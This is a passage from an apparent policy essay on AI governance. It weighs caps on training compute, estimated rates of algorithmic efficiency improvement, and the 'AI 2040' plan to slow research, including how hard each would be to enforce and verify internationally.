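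Liang Wenfeng's remarks fit both views. He complained about bans on chip shipments in 2024, before DeepSeek released V3, so the chip shortage evidently did not prevent the discoveries. Two years later he still thought the shortage was keeping DeepSeek from the lead.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals would limit everyone's training runs, including the leaders'. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Forethought. That would allow SmolLM3's final run but not those of DeepSeek-V3 or MAI-Thinking-1.

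The limit on the size of a training run would allow a surprising amount of research. Microsoft could train every model on its ladder, including the trillion-parameter one, on 100 tokens per active parameter without exceeding it. But Microsoft could not have done the two runs that revealed its bad data mixture, which took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. The limit also would not restrict the number of runs, whereas one of the caps that Barnett considers would restrict an organisation's total operations over a month or some other period.

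The draft assumes that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. This is part of the reason it would also ban some AI research. Forethought points out that if most past gains depended on growing compute, progress under a cap would be slower and the case for banning research would be weaker. The largest current runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a capped developer would have to become 100 times as efficient to match them. The table shows how long that would take at various rates of efficiency improvement.

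| Basis for the rate | Yearly efficiency gain | Years to gain a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's upper estimate for followers, 2023 to 2025 | 60 | 1.1 |
| MIRI's lower estimate for followers, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 1.7 |
| The draft treaty's assumption | 3 | 4.2 |
| Forethought's figure at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017 to 2025 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Byrnes's guess for learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 | 18 |
| The factor of 2.6 in eight years, without the Transformer | 1.13 | Just under 40 |

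A range of one to 40 years is too wide to base a treaty on. The fastest rates are probably wrong for a world with a compute cap, because they come from followers who could copy, and often distil, models that others had trained with more compute. These rates are also overstated if the first model to reach a given level was inefficient, as Epoch AI believes Grok 3 was. The slowest rate is almost certainly wrong too, because it leaves out data and post-training.

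Reasoning models are the clearest warning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. Two more advances of that size would give a capped developer its factor of 100. Forethought suspects that the training behind reasoning models is itself scale-dependent, because a model has to solve some problems before a program can reward it for succeeding, but nobody has measured this properly.

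Past rates may also be a poor guide because, as Barnett notes, scarce compute would push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful in small models. For most of the past decade, the best-funded researchers had little reason to look for such methods, as they could expect a larger cluster the following year. AI systems that do research could also, in effect, add more researchers to the search.

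Enforcement would get harder as well. Barnett mentions methods for training one model across several distant sites, which could make a large run look like several small ones. Josephson adds that because some improvements help at any scale, a threshold that seems safe today may permit dangerous abilities later. The cap would have to come down over time, and each reduction would make it apply to a larger number of ordinary companies.

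### Letting compute grow while slowing research

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, the group's plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

Forethought mainly objects that this growth would make undiscovered methods much easier to find. Suppose a method gives an efficiency gain of 1.2× at 10²⁶ FLOP, small enough for a team to overlook or dismiss as a measurement error. If its gain grew with compute as quickly as the Transformer's did in the small experiments, it would exceed 100× at 10³² FLOP. A method might not keep improving at that rate over a millionfold increase in compute. Even so, a regulator would be trying to stop thousands of researchers from noticing a gain that became easier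 to see every year.

A supporter of the plan could reply that noticing a method's value still requires an experiment, and that inspectors might closely watch the very few organisations able to run one at 10³² FLOP. This is a fair answer for methods that show their value only in enormous runs. It works less well for a method like the Transformer, which a small team could find on old hardware and then give to an organisation with a large cluster.

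If companies can rebuild unpublished know-how with enough compute, the plan gives them the means to regenerate what it is meant to hold back. The plan looks better if skill is scarce, because the regulator then has a limited number of experienced people and teams to watch. Even so, the plan's compute market might help those teams. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cap-and-trade system in which developers would buy permits for compute. A company that learned more from each experiment could afford to pay more for a permit, so the permits would tend to go to the companies with the best researchers.

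The plan also needs China's agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin, and gives the familiar objection to acting alone, that China would continue its research. Semafor reports criticism from accelerationists, who see no reason to slow down because they reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

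An agreement with China would be harder to verify for research than for chips. Large clusters need a great deal of equipment and power, and each country could try to inspect the other's. Half of Barnett's techniques needed no more than eight H100s, which would fit in an ordinary office. A government that agreed to stop such research could not easily show that it had, so its rival would have little reason to believe it.
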